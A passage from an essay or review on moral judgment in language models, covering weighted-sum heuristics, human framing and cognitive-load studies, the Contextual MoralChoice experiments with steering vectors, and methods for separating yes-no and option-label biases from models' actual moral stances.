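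This resembles the weighted-sum formula and suggests how a model could acquire one. If people condemn acts in their writing roughly in proportion to the harm they perceive, a model trained to predict that writing will do better if it tracks signs of harm.

Two parts of Schein and Gray's theory fit a weighted sum less well. They compare moral judgment to fire, which needs heat, oxygen and fuel together. An adult who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but without a victim the act lacks the force of a moral wrong. In a plain sum, enough disgust would make up for the missing harm. Schein and Gray also argue that people who already think an act is wrong see more harm in it. The features would then depend partly on the verdict, but their values must be set before the formula can calculate a verdict.

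### Accidents, intentions and mental load

Experiments with distracted people provide some evidence of how people judge harm quickly. In *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, Buon and colleagues showed adults cartoons of people who caused harm by accident or on purpose, or who were present when the victims hurt themselves. According to the review *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, some participants judged the characters while doing verbal shadowing (repeating speech aloud as they heard it). Participants without this task excused accidents because the person meant no harm, while those doing it gave more weight to the harm caused than to the innocent intention. Shadowing did not selectively impair their ability to detect intentions, so they seem to have recognized the intentions but given them less weight.

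Martin, Buon and Cushman compared this shift with child development in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent-Based Moral Judgment* (2021). As children grow up, they give less weight to outcomes and more to intentions. Adults under cognitive load shift in the opposite direction, and the change has the same characteristic features.

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that cognitive load makes people judge accidental harm more harshly but doesn't change how they judge attempted harm. If load simply reduced the weight of intention, people should also become more lenient toward someone who tried to hurt another person and failed, since the bad intention is the main thing against him. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people react quickly to harm and need effort to override that reaction once they know the person meant well. On that reading, load interferes with the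 override. A defender of the weighted sum could make innocent intention a separate feature, but would then have to explain why load affects only that feature.

*I think, therefore I forgive* (Patil and Trémolière, 2018), a set of studies with 4,879 participants in all, found no effect of time pressure, reminders of death or a dot-pattern memory task on judgments of accidental harm. Better reasoners did judge accidents less harshly, and the same researchers confirmed this in *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* (2021), but the finding is correlational. *Judging accidental harm* also links reasoning style to the weight people give to intention and severity. Kupfer and colleagues add that people may blame someone for an accident because they think she should have been more careful, which is a good reason.

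For a language model, answering in a single pass instead of after a chain of thought is probably the nearest equivalent to a person repeating speech while judging a cartoon, though the match is not close. The human studies make it plausible that a judge could add up harm without correcting the total, but they are not evidence that models do so.

### Small rules that add up to exact answers

A finding about arithmetic gives more direct support because it concerns language models themselves. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four base models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching, copying in outputs from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads carried the numbers to the last position, and neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the answer. About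 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to do this.

Most of these neurons implement crude rules. One activates for subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, the two together would favor 158, 168 and 178. No single rule picks out 158, but each raises its logit slightly, and together these increases produce the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind and called the combination a "bag of heuristics".

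The parallel with the formula is close, since a neuron's activity corresponds to f and its effect on the logit corresponds to w. But every number in "226 − 68 =" is relevant, so the models had nothing to filter out. The study therefore supports the idea that models add up weighted features, but it doesn't test whether they lack a filter for irrelevant ones.

Later work complicates this picture. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models work digit by digit, which is more orderly than applying a loose collection of rules. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which models solving word problems first represented the operation abstractly and then carried it out. The moral equivalent would be to identify the kind of case before weighing anything, a step that a heuristic field lacks. By contrast, *Language Models Compare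 Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds heuristics in another numerical task. Arithmetic therefore offers a precedent for both heuristic and deliberate moral reasoning.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for the heuristic field runs as follows:

1. Language models detect harm features in the cases they judge.
2. Each feature makes its own contribution to the verdict, and the contributions add up.
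3. The contributions stay the same whether or not the feature matters in the case.
4. So the verdict is a heuristic one, even when it is correct.

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues generated 50 scenarios in eight versions each. The versions varied, for example, whether the harm was a necessary means to the agent's goal or only a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated harm used as a means as less permissible, as people did. Whether the agent acted or failed to act had no clear effect. In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues took stories from 24 cognitive science papers and found that models responded to the factors those papers had studied but weighted them quite differently from people. All of these models are now old.

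The objection, as with other minimal pairs, is that the wording changes along with the facts, so the model may be responding to the wording. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) conjectures that concrete harm, not moral vocabulary, triggers ethics-related activity in that model. If that is right, the objection is somewhat weaker for that model.

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a tiny network on choices from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The network is not a language model, and its only inputs are lists of who is on each side. Adding a pregnant woman to one side raised the probability of sparing that side by about 0.12, and adding a criminal lowered it by about 0.10. The researchers then worked out a weight for each type of character,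 multiplied it by the number of those characters on each side, and compared the totals. The side with the larger total matched the network's choice in 92% of test cases, compared with 78% for always guessing the more common answer. So a network that learns from human choices can end up close to a weighted sum, although this one used inputs its designers had chosen and did not have to extract them from a story.

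A plain weighted sum cannot capture how one moral consideration changes the weight of another. A knife wound counts heavily against an attacker but hardly at all against a surgeon whose patient has agreed to the operation. Researchers could test whether a model simply adds these features by describing the same act with and without injury, and with and without consent. If it does, injury should shift the log-odds of its verdict by the same amount whether or not there is consent.

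Rigid rules are less of a problem than they look. Singh and colleagues tested ten open models with at most 26 billion parameters on 90 dilemmas, and nine of them put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm. This looks like a fixed prohibition, yet a sum can imitate one if its weights are steep enough. The benchmark's own scoring formula does this by giving the lowest-priority rule a weight of 1 and each higher rule a weight of

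(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in how well a model follows a rule that the score should register. With β = 1, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each exceeds the total of those below it. Singh and colleagues use the formula to score answers, and they don't claim that models compute it. It does show that a flat refusal to kill is compatible with adding.

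The sum is a heuristic because each feature contributes a fixed amount, whether or not it matters in the case. This premise is the hardest to test because people rarely mention details for no reason. A model that reads about the farmer's phone might infer that she couldn't see whether anyone was standing in the field, and then the shift in its verdict reflects a reasonable guess. Researchers can rule out this guess by stating that the field was empty and that she knew it. They can also measure how far a feature moves the log-odds in a case where it matters and in one where it doesn't. Dividing the second shift by the first should give 1 for a model that uses the heuristic and 0 for one that ignores irrelevant features. A model that only partly ignores them would fall in between. I think real systems are quite likely to be like this.

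The main objection to calling the result a heuristic is that careful deliberation would also produce a graded sum. Someone who weighs a child's life against a pharmacy's loss is adding considerations of different sizes, and should be less certain when the two sides are close in weight. Sensitivity to severity, intermediate probabilities and verdicts that change easily near a tie therefore fit both heuristic and deliberate reasoning.

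Sharp preferences don't settle the matter either. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' Moral Machine preferences are almost deterministic, while people's are more graded. Multiplying every weight in the formula by four would also sharpen preferences, turning a probability of 0.69 into 0.96. The objection therefore defeats any argument for the heuristic field based on graded verdicts. It doesn't apply to arguments based on irrelevant content, because a careful weigher would give that content no weight.

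### Four rival explanations

The weighted sum may reflect a general sense of good and bad that the model applies to thefts, meals and buildings alike, rather than harm specifically. If so, unpleasant content should push a verdict toward "wrong" even when nobody gets hurt, and the same internal components should handle moral and non-moral evaluation. Liga and colleagues found such a shared pathway in all 14 small open models they tested. This favors general evaluation over a mechanism reserved for harm, although the model could also gather information about harm earlier and then send it through the shared pathway. Testing models on serious injuries described in cheerful language and harmless messes described in disgusting language would help to distinguish these explanations.

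A model could also represent several moral dimensions separately, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Changing the amount of harm should then not change its assessment of unfairness, and researchers should be able to weaken one dimension without weakening the others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate directions for different moral concerns and takes them as support for pluralism over a single scale of harm. Schein and Gray would answer that these concerns are all varieties of perceived harm. Even if the dimensions are separate, a model could still add them up without checking whether each is relevant, so separate dimensions would be stronger evidence against the claim that verdicts depend only on harm than against the claim that they are heuristic.

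The weighted-sum account faces a stronger challenge if models apply principles when they reason in writing. In that case, editing a decisive step should change the verdict, and irrelevant details should lose their influence once the model has set out what matters. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* concludes that, with better prompting, even some smaller models do well at identifying and weighing moral considerations. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, all ten models responded to an explicit order of priorities in the prompt, though several failed to follow rankings such as humans over animals and animals over robots. Fixed weights can't explain that response. A defender of the account would have to let instructions change the weights, or limit the heuristic field to answers given without instructions or written reasoning.

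Finally, the model may have a settled judgment that the answer format distorts. Suppose the judgment contributes 0.5 in log-odds toward "wrong", and listing an option first adds 0.8 toward that option. With "wrong" listed first, the log-odds of "wrong" are 1.3, a probability of 0.79. With "wrong" listed second, the log-odds are −0.3, a probability of 0.43, so the verdict flips although the judgment hasn't changed. Averaging the two log-odds recovers the original 0.5. Goel and colleagues similarly averaged their network's probabilities over both orders because its answers depended on which group came first. If format is the whole explanation, changes to the question should move the answer, but irrelevant changes to the story should not. If the farmer's phone still affected the answer with reordered options, new labels and free-text answers, the effect would have to come from how the model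 judges the story.

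## When a change of content should not change a verdict

A farmer who opens her sluice gate with a phone is as much to blame for any harm as one who opens it by hand, provided that using the phone doesn't change what she knows. Every test for moral heuristics relies on a similar judgment about which details matter, because a changed verdict is evidence of a heuristic only if the new detail gave the model no reason to change its answer.

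### What makes content relevant

Content is morally relevant to an act if it gives a reason for or against the act, or if it is evidence about such a reason. Snoswell and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts whatever "reasonably ought to have some bearing" on what to do. The evidence condition matters because stories leave a lot out, and readers infer the missing details from whatever information they have.

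Suppose Anna promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and didn't show up. Someone asks a model whether she acted wrongly, then asks again with one detail changed.

The verdict should stay the same if the friend is moving to number 41 instead of number 14. No moral theory treats a house number as a reason, and the number isn't evidence about anything Anna did. The same goes for labeling "wrong" as option B instead of option A.

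Moral theories disagree about whether the verdict should change if the friend is Anna's brother. Many people think we owe our families more than we owe others, while a strict utilitarian gives the tie itself no weight. Theories also disagree about whether personal force matters, such as whether pushing a man off the footbridge by hand is worse than using a lever to drop him through a trapdoor to the same death.

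Rain on Saturday could matter to the verdict. It doesn't cancel a promise by itself, but it could have flooded the road or led the friend to postpone. A sympathetic description can also carry relevant information. If the story introduces Anna as a kind, tired woman who never forgets a birthday, she is more likely to have had a good excuse, even though birthdays have nothing to do with moving house.

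A harder case is a sentence saying that the friend sat on the boxes that evening and cried. On a theory that judges acts by their actual results, the crying is part of the harm and counts against what Anna did. On a theory that judges acts by what the agent could foresee, it matters only as evidence of how much the friend was relying on Anna. If the story already says that the friend had no other help and that Anna knew it, the crying adds almost nothing on the second theory but still counts on the first. Many emotional details in experiments are like this.

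A detail is morally irrelevant only within a particular case, so researchers have to check it there. A house number, for example, would matter if someone had gone to the wrong door. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) deliberately added details that would matter morally in other circumstances but not in the case being judged. Two experts reviewed the additions and had reached almost total agreement by the thirtieth case. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers audited 100 edited dilemmas and both judged that every edit preserved the core moral conflict. This is a weaker check because some of the edits in that study have narrators admit to a pattern of behavior, which can leave the conflict intact and still be evidence about the narrator.

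### What a shifted verdict can prove

If the model condemns Anna when the house is number 14 and excuses her when it is number 41, no good reasoning leads from the number to the verdict. Once the researcher has asked often enough to rule out chance, the number must have worked as a cue. Relying on a cue need not be a heuristic in the strict sense. A preference for option A, for example, is just a bias, because the first option is no likelier than the second to be right. Either way, the shift shows that the verdict depended partly on something that isn't a reason.

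When the word "brother" changes a model's verdict, the model may have reacted to the word, or it may have applied a view about family that many thoughtful people hold. The change therefore doesn't show that the model relied on a heuristic.

With a sympathetic description, a model could change its verdict by reasoning perfectly well about what probably happened. Its probability of answering "wrong" would be

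P(wrong | text) = Σ P(wrong | m) × P(m | text), with the sum running over the possible explanations m of Anna's absence.

Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 if the woman in a story had no excuse for what she did, and 0.2 if she had a good one. If the plain story leaves a 30% chance that she had a good excuse, the overall probability of "wrong" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If describing her as kind raises that chance to 60%, the probability falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The verdict flips, although the model has treated her kindness only as evidence that she had a good excuse.

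As with the farmer's empty field, researchers can close this loophole by stating the missing fact in both versions, here that Anna forgot. When the moral relevance of a detail is disputed, they can specify the moral theory instead. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* defines a coherent policy as one that stays the same while the features relevant to its target stay the same, and responds when they change. The target can be any set of values or principles. If a developer instructs a model to treat everyone impartially, kinship becomes irrelevant, and a model whose verdict still changes with the word "brother" fails the developer's own standard.

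### Tests that leave nothing to filter out

Most evaluations don't require a model to separate relevant from irrelevant content. Among the 69 papers in their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found only one in which models had to pick the moral details out of a raw stream of information, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), which used text adventure games. Snoswell and colleagues call the usual practice of highlighting the relevant features in advance "moral packaging", and liken it to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the remaining 1%. When nearly everything in a story is relevant, checking each feature will lead to the same verdict as a heuristic field that involves no checking.

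Twenty-three of the papers examine whether models weigh the relevant features, though some do so only indirectly, by changing a scenario and observing the response. Three test whether a model can tell that it needs more information. In Anna's case, the sensible response would be to ask her why she didn't come. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, and some later studies do hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

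### Contextual MoralChoice

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a systematic experiment on changes of content. They started with dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection in which one of two actions breaks a rule such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive". With help from GPT-4o, they wrote up to three variations of each dilemma and reviewed them by hand. The resulting dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base dilemmas, 108 of them with all three variations.

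In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variation adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The relational variation replaces the hostages with "your family". In every version, the choice is between killing the leader and refusing to.

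Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 instruction-tuned models with reasoning switched off, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were recent when they ran the tests in November 2025. Each model answered each version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. This averages out much of the effect of format. The main measure is

shift = P(rule-breaking action | variation) − P(rule-breaking action | base dilemma).

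In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned toward keeping the rule. Nearly all of them then moved toward breaking it under each variation, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The added consequences had the largest effect on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationships. Models that seldom broke rules in the base dilemmas shifted about as much as models that often did. GPT-5.1 shifted by 5.3 points for consequences, 3.7 for emotion and 4.7 for relationships, and turning on its reasoning changed these figures by less than 1.5 points. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reasoning cut the shift for consequences from 17.5 to 11.6 points and changed the other two very little.

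None of this shows that the models used a heuristic. Preventing further crimes is a new reason to kill the leader, and almost any moral theory would give it some weight. The screams are evidence of how much the hostages are suffering, though a reader could have guessed that without them. Whether the family tie should matter is disputed. Every variation also favors breaking the rule, so we would expect both a careful judge and a model that adds up cues to move in that direction.

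Sauter and Schirmer nevertheless describe the models' sensitivity as "pattern-based mimicry". Their best evidence is the size of some individual shifts. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT-4-series and Claude models completely reversed their choice when the text mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety". Anxiety is a real harm, but it's hard to see how it could justify so large a shift. In other dilemmas the models shifted too little. When the agent was under military orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations changed people's answers a lot but barely affected the models'.

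These examples suggest bad weighing of reasons rather than a lack of them. To distinguish the two, the experiment would need a fourth variation that adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the make of the recorder that captured the screams. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no such control.

### How people answered

They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma. The table shows the average shifts toward breaking the rule, in percentage points.

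| | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, 108 dilemmas | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Closed models, 108 dilemmas | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| People, 20 dilemmas | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

People responded most to relationships and least to consequences, the reverse of the models' average order. The reversal probably isn't due to the 20 dilemmas involving only four moral rules, because consequences also had the largest average effect on models for three of those four. The order among people is much less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily: 4 to 13 points for consequences, 4 to 18 for emotion and 5 to 19 for relationships.

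Participants were told to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this is why consequences influenced them least, since on a dual-process account, weighing consequences takes slow reasoning. I doubt this explanation, because people in other experiments often chose the utilitarian option immediately.

A model that agrees with people about the base dilemmas doesn't necessarily respond to changes as they do. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people most often, on 65% of the base dilemmas. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts under the emotional variation followed people's more closely across dilemmas (a rank correlation of 0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini). For GPT-5.1, the correlations were close to zero for all three variations. With only 20 dilemmas, though, any correlation below about 0.45 could be due to chance.

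### Raising and lowering sensitivity

Sauter and Schirmer also changed how strongly one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, responds to context. They ran pairs of base and varied dilemmas through it and subtracted one hidden state h from the other at the last token of the prompt. They then averaged the differences into a steering vector s:

s = Σ wᵢ (h(variationᵢ) − h(baseᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ.

The weight wᵢ is the amount by which the variation raised the probability of the rule-breaking action in pair i, or zero if it didn't. When the model answers a new dilemma, the method replaces h with h + αs and rescales the result to the length of h. A positive α should make the model more sensitive to the context, and a negative α should make it less sensitive.

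On 32 dilemmas not used to build the vectors, moving α by 1 changed the shift by about 2.2 points for consequences, 2.6 for emotion and 1.7 for relationships. Scores on general tests of knowledge, language and ethics fell by at most a few points. The method can therefore control this model's answers, but it doesn't make the model disregard the context. On the fitted line for emotion, the shift goes from about +2 points without steering to about −11 at α = −5, so the model breaks the rule less often with the screams than it did without them.

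Adding the vectors to base dilemmas, which contain no screams, family or extra consequences, also made rule-breaking more likely. Because the weights are larger for pairs in which the answer moved toward rule-breaking, each vector may contain a general push in that direction along with anything specific to emotion or family. It would be useful to test the relational vector on dilemmas in which family loyalty is a reason to keep the rule.

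### Whether people set the right standard

Comparing models with people assumes that people's answers are worth matching, which is doubtful when irrelevant content affects people too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which tests models with irrelevant emotional material, cites research in which the smell of cinnamon rolls and the level of background noise affected human moral judgments. A model that reproduced those effects would match people more closely, but its judgments would be worse. Sauter and Schirmer give a similar warning about their own survey, in which people favored their families and 86% of participants had a European background.

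Snoswell and colleagues have a more basic objection. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so a researcher has to combine their answers, and the combination can be incoherent even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people agree that Anna acted wrongly if and only if she made a firm promise and had no excuse. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks she made a firm promise but had an excuse, and the third thinks she had no excuse but never made a firm promise. Two of the three believe that she promised, two believe that she had no excuse, and two believe that she did nothing wrong. A model trained to match the majority on each question would contradict itself.

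The survey data may not even come from people. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses in online survey research may be compromised, and one study in which language models were involved in up to 45% of submissions. Using another language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because researchers would first have to know that it can identify the relevant facts.

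Experts provide a better standard, but an imperfect one. *MoReBench*, a benchmark from 2025, scores models' moral analyses against checklists that philosophers wrote. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that 44% of these checklists broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote checklists themselves, they covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' considerations. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%, more than Gemini, but its own analyses of the same cases scored only 54%, so listing considerations that might matter seems to be much easier than using them.

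Snoswell and colleagues would ask instead whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. Treating similar cases alike is the easiest of these to test without a reference verdict. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, rewording a scenario without changing its moral content shifted frontier models' rate of taking an action by up to 99 percentage points, which is a failure regardless of which action is right.

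Such a test still relies on human judgment about which changes matter, but that judgment is easier to trust than people's verdicts. Someone whose answer shifted with the smell of cinnamon rolls would probably agree, on reflection, that it shouldn't have. People disagree about whether family ties should affect a verdict, so researchers who vary them have to state first which moral view they are testing the model against.

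## Question wording and answer format

Researchers can keep a moral story the same and change only the question at the end. This avoids most arguments about which details are morally relevant, because the details don't change. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve of what Anna did?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose what Anna did?" If it answers "no" to both, neither answer shows its view of what Anna did, but a study that asks only one of the questions will still record a verdict.

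### Models that say "no" either way

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, ran four studies of how language models decide realistic dilemmas or advise people on them. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all of which newer models have since replaced. The first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. They usually recommended doing nothing when a cost–benefit calculation conflicted with a moral rule.

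Like people, the models tended to prefer inaction even when acting would do more good, but this omission bias was stronger in the models. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who asks for help shortly before you have to leave for a meeting. People might split evenly between staying and leaving, while a model would always advise staying to talk, because that means carrying on as you are.

A model that recommends inaction may only be biased toward answering "no". When the question is "Should he steal the medicine?", a bias toward inaction and a bias toward "no" produce the same answer. Asking "Should he leave the medicine on the shelf?" separates them, because recommending inaction now requires a "yes".

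In their second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording of their questions in this way. The models again favored inaction, and most also leaned toward "no" whatever the question was, so their advice could flip with the wording. An earlier version of the paper names GPT-4o as the exception. The human participants did not lean toward "no". A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, and the models showed both biases again.

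A model's preference for inaction might follow from a principle, since many moral views treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, but no principle recommends answering "no" to both a question and its opposite. A chatbot biased toward "no" could give opposite advice to two people in the same position if one asks "Should I report my colleague?" and the other asks "Should I keep quiet?"

To find the source of the biases, the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, these were the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which its developers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed the biases clearly, and Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots. The study tested only one model family, so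 it can't show the effects of other developers' training, and later models lean in different directions.

### Framing effects in people

People's moral judgments also change with how an outcome is described. In the 2021 meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on descriptions that stress either the good or the bad side of an outcome, such as lives saved or lives lost. When each person saw only one description, the difference between the groups was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced this to 0.22.

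These effects come from how a text describes the case and are distinct from a lean toward "no". The difference matters when researchers compare models with people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that people had seen, so that the answers would be comparable. It also warns that option order and labels may sway the models, and it adds checks. These are necessary because identical questions don't measure the same thing in models and people if only one group leans toward "no".

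### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

The labels on the options can matter as much as the question. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models broadly agreed with people on sparing humans over pets and saving more lives, though Llama 2 and PaLM 2 differed from people in other ways.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. They used 50,000 scenarios, each with two outcomes labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2". The model made a clear choice in 80% of them and divided its choices fairly evenly, with 53% for Case 1. Its apparent preferences were nearly identical to those Takemoto reported.

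They then replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)". The model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences on the nine dimensions, such as age and social status, almost entirely reversed. When they kept the original labels but swapped them, so that the first outcome was "Case 2" and the second was "Case 1", the model strongly favored "Case 1" regardless of what happened in it.

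The program that generated the scenarios spread the characters unevenly between the labels, so a preference for a label can look like a moral preference. If the outcome that spares the young is Case 1 in 60% of scenarios, a model that always picks Case 1 will spare the young 60% of the time and appear to have a preference based on age. With a balanced set of scenarios, some models chose more or less at random on several dimensions. Small changes to the prompt still altered the preferences of every model tested.

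Oh and Demberg's data are not enough to support their conclusion that Llama-2-7B-chat lacks moral reasoning capabilities in these scenarios. A model that slightly prefers to save more people but is overwhelmingly biased toward answering "(B)" will give almost the same answers as a model without that preference. Oh and Demberg also report that models stayed accurate under the same prompt changes when the scenario was not a dilemma, so the format may determine the answer only when nothing else does.

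### What a single "yes" contains

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates a model's moral judgment from the effects of the answer format. Suppose a prompt asks "Do you approve?" and ends with "Answer only with yes or no." A model that answers "yes" affirms what the question proposes, writes the word "yes" and picks the option mentioned first. A bias toward any of these three would produce the same answer. Asking "Do you oppose?" instead can show that something other than the judgment influenced the answer, but not which of the three biases it was.

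Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, from small, fast ones to Claude Opus 5, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The 20 dilemmas came from the materials of Cheung and colleagues, 19 word for word and one adapted, and covered subjects including sacrificing people, redistributing money and assisted dying. The experiment ran from June to August 2026 and included 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh conversation. Some models refused to answer two of the dilemmas, both about a vet, so the main comparisons use the other 18. The number of trials makes the estimate for each dilemma precise, but the 18 dilemmas may still not be representative.

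In every dilemma, one course of action follows a simple cost–benefit calculation and the other follows a moral rule. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when "yes" is the word that endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is that word. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (for the rule) to +1 (for the cost–benefit course of action), and b measures its pull toward "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). The numbers in this example are invented.

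| | Model that leans toward "no" | Model without a lean |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" to "Do you approve?" | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "yes" to "Do you oppose?" | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| p₊ | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| p₋ | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| z | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| b | −0.50 | 0 |

Opposing the cost–benefit course means rejecting it, so p₋ is the probability of answering "no" to the second question. Both models favor it slightly and equally. A study using only "Do you approve?" would find that the first model rejects the course, while a study using only "Do you oppose?" would find that the same model strongly supports it.

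To separate the word from its position, Huang asked every question with "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". When "yes" comes first, b contains the pull toward the word plus the pull toward the first position. When "no" comes first, b contains the pull toward the word minus the pull toward the first position. Therefore

word = ½(b with "yes" first + b with "no" first),

position = ½(b with "yes" first − b with "no" first).

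If the first model's b is −0.50 with "yes" first and −0.30 with "no" first, its word term is −0.40 and its position term is −0.10. The model therefore has a strong bias toward the word "no" and a weak bias toward whichever answer comes last.

The word term still mixes two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmation. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". Varying the verb, the meaning of the letters and the order of the options gives eight forms of each question. A model with a settled view affirms in exactly half of them, since a model that affirms that it approves should also deny that it opposes. Huang calls a systematic excess of affirmations "verdict attachment" and calculates it as twice the share of affirmative answers, minus one. A model that affirms 60% of the time therefore scores 0.20.

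### Two models with opposite profiles

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest contrast between "approve" and "oppose" questions, at −0.91. The probability that it endorsed a course of action was on average 91 percentage points lower when "yes" expressed the endorsement than when "no" did. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. Its verdict attachment was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. With letters in place of words, it no longer leaned toward the negative answer but leaned toward the letter B. Many of its replies didn't follow the required format, so fewer than half of the planned sets of matched questions were complete. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar profile, with a total contrast of −0.74.

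Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time when it answered with letters, a verdict attachment of +0.42. An ordinary test for yes-no bias would not detect this, because the model's contrast (−0.08) and word term (−0.03) were both close enough to zero to be chance. The result held when Huang replaced A and B with 1 and 2, plus and minus signs, or other pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern less strongly.

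The combination is puzzling because "yes" is also an affirmation, so a general bias toward affirming should have raised Luna's word term. Either a bias toward the word "no" cancels it, or the bias toward affirming arises only when the model has to translate its answer into a code.

In a further experiment, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with pairs of full questions about opposite courses of action, closer to those of Cheung and colleagues. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% interval that included zero, and a word term of −0.29 toward "no" appeared. So the +0.42 is a real effect of asking Luna whether it approves or opposes, not a general trait of the model. In the two Claude models that Huang retested, the lean toward "no" grew, from −0.91 to −0.96 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.94 in Haiku 4.5.

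Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both "approve" and "oppose", but it didn't deny both when it answered with letters. The verbs were the same in both formats, so the printed word "no" must have been the main cause. Someone who can't decide might honestly neither approve nor oppose, since the two aren't perfect opposites, but if that explained the model's answers, it should have denied both with letters too.

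### Close calls and settled cases

To compare a model's yes-or-no answers with its judgment, Huang needed a measure of the judgment that didn't use "yes" or "no". The models rated how acceptable each course was on a numerical scale. Huang varied the scale, its direction and the wording, then converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1. The model's stance on a dilemma is

θ = average rating of the cost–benefit course − average rating of the rule-following course.

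Ratings of 0.70 and 0.50 give a θ of 0.20, a mild preference for the cost–benefit course. Huang then fits the yes-or-no answers with two more numbers, m and s:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

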